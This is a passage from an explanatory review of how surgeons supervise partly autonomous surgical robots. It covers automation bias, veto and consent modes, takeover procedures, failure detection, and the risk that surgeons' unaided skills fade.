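wrong proposals caught = N × w × c

false rejections = N × (1 − w) × f

In the experiment, participants rejected 39.4% of wrong proposals (*c*) and 23.1% of correct ones (*f*). If these rates held with a better robot that is wrong once in 100 proposals, only one rejection in 59 would be justified. Surgeons may well stop objecting if their objections nearly always turn out to be mistaken.

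False rejections also change the calculation of when a question is worth asking. Leaving aside the seconds that the question takes, review does more good than harm when

w × c × harm of a wrong step > (1 − w) × f × cost of a false rejection

A wrong step has to be at least 5 times as bad as a false rejection when 10% of proposals are wrong, and at least 58 times as bad when 1% are wrong. Rinsing the wrong spot meets neither threshold, but cutting the wrong duct easily meets both, since a false rejection there adds a few seconds of dissection or means the surgeon does the step by hand.

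These calculations hold only if surgeons catch the same share of errors however rare the errors are, which is unlikely. Nearly a third of the overlays in the experiment were wrong, and a robot used on patients would have to be wrong far less often.

### From still frames to a live operation

Surgeons might catch more wrong proposals in a real operation than they did with still frames. They can move the camera, pull on the tissue to see what is attached to it, and remember what they uncovered earlier. They may also check more carefully because accepting a bad overlay could injure the patient.

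But surgeons might also do worse in the operating room, where they are talking to the nurse, watching for bleeding and perhaps four hours into the day's list. Real software's errors may be harder to spot than errors researchers drew, because software tends to go wrong on images that also confuse surgeons. STITCHES likewise cautions that mock overlays on static frames can't show how real systems will perform.

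The accuracy of diagnostic software can depend on who produces the image it analyses. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review article, describes an experiment in which Edström and colleagues had 20 operators use such software while scanning the same five patients' thyroids with ultrasound. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, since the choice of view and the pressure on the probe affect the image. The operators' recommendations on whether to take a biopsy were no more accurate with the software (69.2%) than before (69.8%). Five patients are too few for firm conclusions, but a surgeon at a console also controls the camera, so a poor view could mislead both the software and the surgeon checking it.

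Trials in live operations have begun. A trial registration on the website Syfrah describes one in which software colours safe areas green and unsafe areas red on an operating-room monitor during gallbladder removal. The software doesn't control any instruments, and surgeons can ask the research coordinator to switch the overlays off at any time. The registration contains no results.

### Overlays that make surgeons' choices safer

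Several experiments have found that AI overlays help surgeons. In most of them, the software only marked anatomy, and the surgeon decided what to do.

Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, studied the removal of part of the stomach for cancer. Twenty surgeons watched short recorded scenes from four operations and drew a line where they would open the tissue next to the pancreas. Then they watched the same scenes with the pancreas and nearby vessels highlighted, and drew the line again. Three experts scored each line from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 5 (ideal) without knowing which ones the surgeons had drawn with the highlighting.

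With the overlay, the odds that a line was unsafe (a score of 1 or 2) fell to a quarter (odds ratio 0.25). If half of the unaided lines were unsafe, that would mean 20% were unsafe with the overlay; if a fifth were, about 6%. The average score rose by 0.64 points.

The overlay may not explain all of the improvement. Every surgeon drew the unaided line first, so the second attempt also benefited from another look at the same scene. A fairer design would have had half of them start with the overlay. The participants were also fairly inexperienced, having led a median of three such operations.

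The researchers used a fairer design to test how quickly surgeons could find the main artery to the liver. Half of the surgeons had the software's overlay for the first three cases and the other half had it for the last three. The overlay saved 9.5 seconds on average, and everyone found the right artery with or without it. The software outlined the artery poorly. Its score was 0.28 out of 1 on the usual measure, which is the area where its outline and an expert's overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. Apparently a rough mark was enough to direct surgeons' eyes to the artery, which they could then see for themselves, but a robot about to close a clip needs a far more exact position.

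*An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study on gallbladder removal with ten trainees. The software coloured the gallbladder's surface and an "alert zone" near the bile ducts. Trainees correctly judged whether an incision point was safe 58% of the time with the original videos and 90% with the enhanced ones. Each percentage is based on about 50 answers. Both groups of trainees worked without help first, so some of the gain may come from practice. The researchers left out patients with moderately or severely inflamed gallbladders, whose anatomy is hardest to read.

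Morais and colleagues measured what surgeons did when the overlay was wrong, which neither of the other two studies reports. The results don't conflict, because surgeons can make better choices on average with software that is mostly right and still follow it when it is wrong.

### Noticing an injury while it happens

In veto mode the surgeon has to watch the robot and stop it in time. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* (2026), a randomized study by Ryu, Kamada and colleagues, gives an idea of how hard that is. The researchers showed 150 surgeons five clips of keyhole bowel surgery, each two to three minutes long. The operating surgeon injured a ureter, the tube that carries urine from a kidney to the bladder, in two clips and the pancreas in a third. Nothing went wrong in the other two. For half of the viewers, commercial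 software called EUREKA highlighted the ureter or pancreas. The viewers knew that some clips contained an injury, and they had to click when they thought one had occurred.

| Injury | Recognized, with overlay | Recognized, without | Clicked during the injury, with overlay | Clicked during the injury, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 40.0% | 22.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 50.7% | 28.0% | 18.7% | 4.0% |
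| Pancreas | 77.3% | 70.7% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

The overlay clearly helped with the ureters but made no significant difference overall with the pancreas. It didn't cause more false alarms in the two clips without an injury. Even with it, 60% of the surgeons missed the ureteral injury in the routine operation and 49% missed the one in the difficult operation. About four in five failed to mark either injury while it was happening.

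Those two columns on the right are the most relevant to veto mode. The movements that caused the injuries lasted 10 to 18 seconds, several times longer than a 3-second countdown. Without help, only about one surgeon in twenty clicked within that time for the ureteral injuries, and about one in three did for the pancreatic injury. These figures slightly understate the surgeons' ability, because they were told to click once an injury had occurred, not when one seemed likely. In other respects the test was easier than supervising a robot, because the viewers had nothing else to do and expected trouble. The operating surgeons had missed two of the three injuries, which doctors diagnosed only after the operation.

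### Experience protects only partly

The best-known evidence on whether experienced surgeons catch errors that trainees miss comes from breast X-rays. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

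| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave a wrong grade more than half the time when the advice was wrong. The experiment didn't test readers without advice, so it can't show how much of the drop in accuracy the suggestions caused. Some of the mammograms with wrong advice may have been hard to grade anyway.

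Figures like these also show how a system can be useful on average and dangerous when it fails. Advice improves average accuracy as long as the share of wrong suggestions stays below

(accuracy with right advice − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

If the inexperienced readers would have been right 70% of the time alone, advice helps them on average until about 16% of it is wrong. If the very experienced readers would have been right 80% of the time alone, their limit is about 6%. Their limit is lower, even though they resist bad advice better, because they have less to gain from good advice. An expert surgeon therefore needs a more reliable robot than a trainee does to benefit from its proposals. Average accuracy also doesn't measure how serious each error is, so a robot can raise it and still cause more severed bile ducts.

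Ryu and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern. On the pancreatic injury, surgeons without an advanced certificate in keyhole surgery did better with the overlay (81.3%, compared with 63.3% without it), while certified surgeons did worse (70.4%, compared with 84.6%). The second difference amounts to a few people out of 53 and could easily be due to chance.

Senior surgeons can also be too generous towards well-written advice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which Leon and colleagues had surgeons rate five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases. After seeing an expert's reference answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% the other way. Plausible reasoning had misled them about three times as often as they had been too strict. A robot that gives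 a fluent reason for each proposal might mislead surgeons in the same way.

Doctors don't always defer to the machine, though. Sánchez also cites a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' scores on diagnostic cases, from 74% to 76%, even though the model scored 92% on its own. Similarly, the surgeons in the overlay experiment rejected nearly a quarter of the correct suggestions.

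### Why people watch reliable machines less

If a robot is wrong once in 1,000 steps and checking each step takes 3 seconds, a surgeon spends 50 minutes checking for every wrong proposal. At the catch rate from the overlay experiment, stopping one wrong proposal takes more than two hours of checking. With 17 steps per operation, the surgeon would meet a wrong proposal about once in 59 operations, and would learn from the uneventful checks in between that the time could have been spent on something else.

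In an influential 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency as a shift of attention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) adopts this account. On this account, a person looking after both a manual task and an automated one gives more attention to the manual one, because it goes wrong immediately if neglected. This makes more sense the more reliable the machine is, until it fails.

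Merritt and colleagues collect several findings that fit this account. People who missed a machine's failures had looked at its display less often than people who caught them. Moving the display to the middle of the screen didn't help, so the trouble isn't simply that people look in the wrong place. People also caught more failures when the machine failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand. In one experiment, reliability made people complacent only if they had other tasks besides watching the machine.

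In Falezza and colleagues' prostate system, the robot's arms do the assistant's work while the surgeon operates two other arms by hand. This is the combination of manual and automated work that produces complacency. If a robot instead stops before a cut and asks for approval while the surgeon's instruments are at rest, the surgeon only has to check the proposal. Consent mode may therefore have an advantage beyond the pause itself, but only if the surgeon has no other task during that time.

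Expertise is a weak defence against accepting a wrong proposal. Experts know more about gallbladders than novices do, but they have no more attention to give, and they have often spent longer working with a reliable machine. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both groups, and concluded that practice alone doesn't cure complacency and that instructions don't prevent automation bias. Telling surgeons to stay alert doesn't reduce their workload or change the fact that the robot is nearly always right.

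A hospital might try to choose surgeons who are good at monitoring. Merritt and colleagues developed a short questionnaire to measure this and tried it on 475 people online. Answers about monitoring had a correlation of −0.42 with how complacent people expected to be in imagined situations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in expected complacency. Nobody in the study watched a real machine, so the questionnaire is far from ready for use in choosing surgeons.

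### Teaching doctors about AI

One trial suggests that training doctors in how AI goes wrong isn't enough to make them reliably catch its errors. Sánchez reports that doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a language model's wrong advice. The doctors diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, which they could accept, modify or reject. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with error-free suggestions, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

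Letting people experience failures seems to work better than telling them about failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial plant with the help of a diagnostic aid. Those who experienced the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although some still followed wrong advice. For surgeons, this would mean practising on a simulator in which the robot sometimes proposes clipping the wrong duct. The practice would take training time but wouldn't lengthen operations. The effect probably fades over months of correct proposals, so surgeons would need to repeat the training.

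### Deciding before seeing the proposal

Other remedies, called *cognitive forcing*, make people think before they can accept the software's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people. In one, people made their own choice before they saw the suggestion. In another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so surgeons who can choose their own settings might turn such a feature off.

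Deciding first also has a drawback. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested it on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. People tend to stand by what they have already written down. On a surgical robot, surgeons would then accept fewer wrong proposals but also reject more correct ones.

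In the stomach-surgery experiment, surgeons also drew their own line before they saw the overlay, though the experiment didn't test this order as a remedy. Most of the evidence that the overlay helps comes from that sequence, so deciding first doesn't stop surgeons from making good use of later help.

At a console, the surgeon could mark where the next clip should go before the robot shows its own choice. If the two positions match, the robot proceeds. If they don't, the screen shows both. Suppose the surgeon marks the wrong tube in 5% of cases and the robot picks the wrong one in 1%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 2,000 clips. They won't be independent, because unusual anatomy can mislead both, but two separate judgements still protect the patient better than having the surgeon simply approve the robot's choice.

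At 5 seconds per mark, this would add 40 seconds to SRT-H's six clips and two cuts. It would also give the surgeon back some of the thinking that the robot was supposed to take over, which is a reason to reserve it for steps that can't be undone. The marks would also be useful afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for cases in which the clinician went from right to wrong, which a log of only the final decision can't reveal.

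### Delays, reasons and explanations

A delay is simpler to build. The software could lock the accept pedal for 5 seconds before each clip or cut, which would add the same 40 seconds. The surgeon must still be able to reject the proposal during that time. However, the surgeon might not use the delay to study the duct, and a team in a hurry will come to see it as a fault in the machine.

Requiring a reason at least directs the surgeon's attention. For example, the surgeon might have to state before a cut that only two structures enter the gallbladder. Having to answer for a decision may also help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation bias errors in a laboratory task when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But if only rejections needed a reason, accepting would become easier than rejecting,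 which the designer does not want.

Surgeons already make a statement of this kind, and it isn't reliable. Sonoda and colleagues cite a study by Nijssen and colleagues in which surgeons recorded achieving the critical view of safety in 72% of gallbladder removals, but reviewers who watched the videos found it in only 35.2%. The surgeons wrote those records after the operation, and a spoken statement before the cut might be more careful. But after a few hundred repetitions it could become as automatic as pressing the pedal. Requiring the surgeon to point to both structures on the picture would make the statement harder to give by rote.

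Radiologists have done better when shown why the software made its suggestion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that automation bias fell by roughly half, to 32 of 180 decisions, when Pesapane and colleagues added heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the software. When the researchers hadn't tampered with the advice, accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 86.2% for radiologists working alone.

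A heatmap might show a surgeon that the robot is basing its choice of duct on a patch of glare. But it can also look convincing when the robot's reasoning is wrong, and the thyroid review warns that a plausible heatmap doesn't prevent overreliance. The heatmap's colours can also hide tissue, so a designer could show it only while the robot waits for an answer and remove it before the instruments move.

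### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security uses a more direct method to keep screeners alert. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. Screeners see threat images more often and get immediate feedback, and the software measures each person's catch rate.

A surgical robot could likewise insert fake wrong proposals. The surgeon might then see a wrong proposal in every operation instead of one in 59, and would have a reason to keep looking. But unlike a fake bomb in a suitcase, a fake proposal could cause direct harm, because the robot could carry it out if the software failed to block it. Even when the block works, the surgeon has seen a wrong plan for this patient's anatomy during the operation and may remember the wrong duct.

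Planting the errors outside the operation would be safer. Before the day's operations, a surgeon could judge twenty proposals on recorded videos, some of them wrong, and see the results immediately. At 10 seconds each, this would take a little over three minutes. Recordings can't reproduce the workload of a live operation, so the catch rate would probably be higher than in surgery. It would still be useful for a surgeon to learn, before the first patient arrives, that they had accepted three out of five wrong proposals.

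## Taking over by hand once the robot is moving

A surgeon can reject a proposal only before the robot acts on it. After that, the surgeon has to take over by hand, and the robot may already have a needle in the tissue or an artery in its jaws. A search found no experiment that timed surgeons taking over from a partly autonomous robot. The closest evidence comes from a research robot handling raw meat, studies of pilots and drivers, and colonoscopies in patients.

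### Who starts the takeover

For example, a surgeon might start a takeover by pressing a pedal after seeing the clip applier head for the wrong duct. The surgeon knows what is wrong, but the instruments keep moving until the pedal goes down.

In a robot-requested takeover, the software detects a problem and alerts the surgeon. The robot can stop before sending the alert, so a slow response delays the procedure but doesn't leave the robot moving in the meantime. However, the surgeon may have been watching something else and first has to find out what happened.

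*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) points out that relying on the surgeon to step in burdens them heavily, because they must watch constantly and guess what the robot will do next. Relying on the robot to ask for help works only if it can detect its own failures. A surgical robot needs both safeguards, because a wrong duct that looks ordinary may not trigger an alarm, and a surgeon may not notice a needle slipping in the gripper.

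The wording of the request also matters, because a message such as "Needle lost, left arm" directs the surgeon's eyes to the problem and a beep doesn't. A detector based on disagreement between models produces only a number, so a designer who wants a specific message has to add separate checks, such as whether the gripper still holds the needle.

### From noticing to resuming

A complete takeover has seven stages:

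1. **Notice.** The surgeon sees the error or hears the alarm.
2. **Understand.** The surgeon works out which instrument is in trouble and what it is holding.
3. **Decide.** The surgeon chooses between letting the robot finish, stopping it and taking the instruments.
4. **Stop the motion.** The surgeon presses a control and the arms brake.
5. **Reach a safe state.** The robot settles into a *safe state*, a position and grip in which it can stop without harming the patient.
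6. **Align the hand controls.** The console matches the surgeon's hands to the instruments.
7. **Resume.** The surgeon continues by hand, and the software waits until the surgeon gives control back.

One variant of the IX Innovation patent disables the surgeon's controls during a step, which would delay the fourth stage. If the robot misjudges when it can safely stop, the surgeon cannot take over when the patient most needs help.

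While the robot works, the instruments move but the hand controls stay where the surgeon left them, so the two may no longer line up when the surgeon takes over. If the software simply reconnected them, a straight hand control would make a bent instrument straighten, perhaps with a vessel in its jaws. The software can ignore a difference in position by counting only the movements made after reconnection. A difference in angle is harder to ignore, because a surgeon will steer badly if the hand and the instrument tip point in different directions. Motors can turn the hand controls to match the instruments, or the surgeon can turn them while the screen shows the remaining gap.

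The software should also keep the robot's grip closed until the surgeon has squeezed the hand controls to match it. Otherwise, if the surgeon's fingers are apart when they take control, the jaws will open and drop whatever they hold.

### What the robot should hold and what it should release

Freezing every motor at once is safe when an empty instrument is in open space, but it can injure the patient when the instrument is attached to tissue. The responses below are inferred from the mechanics of each situation and have not been tested in trials.

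| What the robot is doing | What can go wrong | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a needle through tissue | The tissue moves with breathing and tears on the rigid needle | Stop pushing, keep hold of the needle, and let the arm give way as the tissue moves |
| Pulling on a vessel or the gallbladder | A continued pull tears it; a sudden release lets it spring out of view | Keep the grip and slacken the pull slowly |
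| Closing a clip on a tube | A half-closed clip slips off or pinches the tube | Hold the jaws still until the surgeon chooses to open or close them |
| Cutting an artery | A partial cut bleeds if the clips don't hold | Hold the blades still and keep the artery in view |
| Pressing on a bleeding point | The bleeding restarts if the instrument lifts | Keep pressing |
| Cutting with electric current | Heat spreads into the tissue under the tip | Switch off the current at once, then back away |

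The robot's correct response also depends on why the surgeon stopped it. If a clip is closing on the wrong duct, the jaws should open. If the camera picture has failed, the jaws should stay where they are, because nobody can see what moving them would do. The robot usually can't distinguish these cases, so it should hold still and wait for the surgeon unless waiting does harm, as it does when the electrosurgical current is on.

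A console could have two stop controls. One would end the task and bring the arms to a safe state. The other would cut power to the motors, for use when an arm itself malfunctions. The team would have to know in advance whether each gripper locks or lets go when it loses power.

A safe state can also become unsafe if the robot holds it too long. A grip that does no damage in ten seconds may crush tissue if it lasts ten minutes, so the robot should keep displaying what it is holding and for how long.

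### How far the tip travels

The distance that an instrument covers before it stops is roughly

distance = speed × response time

In this illustrative calculation, the tip moves at 5 mm per second and the surgeon takes 2 seconds to respond, so the tip travels 10 mm in that time. If it starts 5 mm from the common bile duct and moves towards it, it reaches the duct one second before the surgeon responds.

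Better brakes would hardly help, because nearly all of the stopping distance comes from the time the person takes to respond. An arm moving at 5 mm/s that decelerates at 50 mm/s² travels another 5² / (2 × 50) = 0.25 mm after it starts braking. The table compares ways to shorten the response time and leaves out the braking distance.

| Design | Travel after the error begins | Time for a 30 mm movement |
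|---|---|---|
| 5 mm per second, surgeon responds in 2 seconds | 10 mm | 6 seconds |
| 1 mm per second, same response | 2 mm | 30 seconds |
| 5 mm per second, warning 1.5 seconds before the error | 2.5 mm | 6 seconds |
| 5 mm per second, software boundary that reacts in 0.1 seconds | 0.5 mm | 6 seconds |

Slower motion works whatever the error is, but it costs time. A robot can limit the cost by slowing down only near anatomy that the surgeon wants to protect:

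highest safe speed = (distance to the structure − safety margin) / response time

With a margin of 1 mm and a 2-second response, the robot could move at 7 mm per second when it is 15 mm away, and at 2 mm per second when it is 5 mm away. Covering the last 10 mm at 1 mm per second instead of 5 would add 8 seconds per movement. For SRT-H's six clips and two cuts, that comes to 64 seconds, slightly more than asking for consent before all 17 tasks would take.

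A warning helps only if the software can predict the problem. If the robot announces each movement before it starts, the surgeon at least knows where to look, but still has to recognize the error.

A software boundary is the fastest protection if the robot can accurately locate the structure being protected. Suppose it can locate a duct to within 3 mm, and breathing shifts the duct by another 2 mm. Once reaction and braking distances are added, the boundary has to be nearly 6 mm from the duct's estimated position. The robot then couldn't place a clip planned 5 mm away, so the surgeon would have to place it by hand. If the software has confused two ducts, the boundary protects the wrong one. In a commentary published with *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, the roboticist Russell Taylor argues that robots need models of the individual patient to keep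 their actions within protective boundaries.

Measurements suggest that a 2-second response may be optimistic. In Ryu and colleagues' video study, few of the unaided surgeons clicked within the 10 seconds or more that it took to injure a ureter. In *Automating Surgical Peg Transfer* (2020), a robot doing a standard training exercise took 6.0 seconds on average to pass a block from one gripper to the other and place it on a peg, which was faster than the surgeon in the study. A clinician who took 2 seconds to respond would miss the first third of that movement.

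### Detecting failure on raw meat

When the robot requests the takeover, the software's delay in detecting the failure matters most. In the suturing simulation by Empleo and colleagues, the detector flagged a dropped needle 22 time steps late. Thompson and colleagues tried to detect failure much earlier, on a da Vinci research robot that pulled pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape.

The system works as follows:

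1. A depth camera records the shape of the meat as a cloud of points.
2. Five neural networks, trained in simulation, compare it with the target shape, and each predicts how the gripper should move and turn.
3. As in the suturing simulation, the robot follows the average prediction while the software measures how widely the predictions spread.
4. After the first movement, the networks predict again. If the spread has shrunk enough, the robot continues. If it hasn't, a person finishes the task by remote control.

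The size of the spread was a poor guide to whether an attempt would succeed, but its change after the first movement was a good guide. This is probably because a good first movement brings the meat closer to its target, so the networks' outputs differ less.

The robot succeeded in all 20 trials with familiar shapes and a good grip. It succeeded in 1 of 15 when the researchers gave it a bad grip, an unusual piece of meat or a task that required several different movements. They used 30 trials to set the alarm thresholds and then ran 40 new ones. The robot would have failed 21 of those 40 on its own.

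| Alarm based on | Failures caught (of 21) | False alarms (of 19) | Calls for a person (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread in position | 19 | 4 | 23 |
| Spread in rotation | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Both | 20 | 9 | 29 |

With the position alarm, the robot and person together succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 47.5% for the robot alone. The thresholds came from tests on chicken and also worked on beef. But much of this success depended on the person, since the robot finished only 15 of the 40 trials successfully on its own. The paper's figure of about 78.9% for the robot working by itself counts only the 19 trials in which it needed no help.

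In another task, a person controlled one arm and the robot controlled the other. The position alarm became a nuisance, going off seven times in ten trials when help was needed only once. The rotation alarm went off once, in the trial where help was needed. Thompson and colleagues also consider the harm a needless alarm can do by distracting a supervisor from another patient or robot.

The alarm checks the spread only once, after the first movement, so it can't catch a needle that slips later. The meat used in the tests didn't bleed or move with breathing. The researchers didn't report how long the handovers took. They plan to study handovers in both directions, including when people feel confident giving control back.

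### More automation, worse recovery

Even a timely alarm helps only if the surgeon can do the task by hand when it sounds. The user studies that Colan and colleagues list provide little evidence about this, because they mostly measured task time and workload. In one study of ten participants, a robot that steered the camera shortened the task by about a quarter.

The best general evidence comes from other kinds of work. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments to compare how people perform in routine operation and after the automation fails. Johnson (2025) summarizes their finding: more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people become less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from a failure. Onnasch and colleagues define more automation as a machine taking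 on later stages of a task, such as choosing and acting, or doing more within a stage. By this definition, a robot that proposes a clip and places it is more automated than software that only marks the duct.

Whether a robot makes surgery safer overall depends on how often it fails. The robot reduces total harm as long as the share of operations in which it fails stays below

(harm by hand − harm when the robot works) / (harm after a failure − harm when the robot works)

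Suppose 1% of patients are injured when surgeons operate by hand, 0.5% when a robot works properly, and 20% when the robot fails and the surgeon has to take over. Then the robot is safer than operating by hand if it fails in fewer than one operation in 39. If practice in taking over cuts the 20% to 10%, the limit rises to one in 19. Better takeovers can compensate for a less reliable robot, at least in this invented example.

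Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex real work, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones don't. That concern applies to operating rooms. The meta-analysis is a good reason to test takeovers, but it can't be the source of the 20% in the calculation.

Keeping people involved in the final decision may help them take over. In a simulated flight task described in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified targets while the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster to what they were monitoring than under full automation. This is another advantage of asking for consent before a clip or a cut, since a surgeon who has just approved the step already knows what the robot is about to do.

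Takeover times from automated driving wouldn't carry over directly to surgical robots. A surgeon may first have to match two hand controls to two instruments, while a driver's steering wheel is already connected to the wheels. A car can brake to a standstill in many emergencies, but a robot that stops may still be pulling on an artery. The surgeon also needs to know what each instrument is holding, which has no real equivalent in a car.

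Driving research suggests that people are less ready to take over when they are doing something else. According to the review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), drivers who turn to other tasks are less aware of the situation than people driving by hand, and highly automated cars make it possible to look away. For cars that automate only part of the driving, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed. A surgeon whose head stays in the viewer can't easily pick up a phone, but can still plan the next operation or talk to a trainee.

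A takeover can fail even after the machine has given up control. Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting*, describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had disrupted the speed sensors, and the autopilot had disconnected. The crew lacked effective training for flying by hand in those conditions, and they followed wrong directions from a display that the aircraft's automation still controlled. When control of a surgical robot passes to the clinician because the software has misread the scene, the screen should therefore stop showing the robot's planned path.

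### Does unaided skill fade?

A surgeon who rarely does a step by hand may become worse at it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around suspicious spots. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

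*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Both rates come from examinations without AI, although Rogelberg gives 28.4% as the rate with it.

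Romańczyk told Rogelberg that the doctors may have grown used to looking for the box, much as drivers come to depend on satellite navigation. This is speculation, because the researchers hadn't expected the result and collected no data on its cause.

The study's design does not rule out other explanations. Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI was introduced. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers that a serious gap because inspection time can strongly affect detection. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started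 highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall on their own.

The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% before AI arrived, although this difference was not statistically significant. Doctors who rely on the box might search less carefully even when it is there, but a change in the patients could also have lowered the rates with and without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

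The study drew several replies. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate checks of performance with and without it. In their answer, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

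A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations in three phases and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Mori worked on both studies.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
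|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before AI. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss is still possible. The software also made little difference to these doctors while it was on, so they may never have formed a habit of relying on it.

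The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though the doctors may simply have improved with time. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. In his October 2026 review, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

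For surgical robots, the Polish situation is more relevant, because a surgeon would let the robot do some steps and take over others on the same day. Colonoscopy software helps the doctor only with seeing, and the doctor still does the procedure by hand. A robot that places clips would take away practice in both seeing and working by hand. Until someone measures the effect in surgery, a hospital could have each surgeon do some of the clipping and cutting by hand and record those results separately. O'Keeffe (2026), in *The digital scalpel*, also urges training programmes to preserve basic operating skills because the AI won't always be available.

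### The rest of the team, and open surgery

The surgeon at the console usually sits a few steps from the patient, without sterile gloves. For the first minute or so of an emergency, the people beside the patient have to do anything that must be done by hand, so they also need to know what the robot is doing.

- **The bedside assistant**, who changes the instruments, needs to know what each one is holding. Pulling out a grasper that is still closed on a vessel would tear it. After a takeover, the assistant may also have to exchange an instrument at once, for instance if the robot was holding scissors and the surgeon needs a clip.
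- **The scrub nurse** needs to know which step the robot had reached, so that the right clips and sutures are ready, and whether the robot has dropped a needle. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* foresees scrub nurses supervising robotic assistants as well, which would give them a second machine to watch during an emergency.
- **The anaesthetist** needs to know when the robot is attached to tissue, because a cough or a tilt of the table could then cause a tear. The anaesthetist also needs early notice of bleeding, to prepare fluids and blood.

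One spoken sentence can cover most of this, such as "Taking over, left arm holding the gallbladder, scissors near the artery." It takes about four seconds to say, and the software could show the same information on a monitor that everyone can see. Taylor also says human–robot teams need shared awareness of the situation and clear communication of intent.

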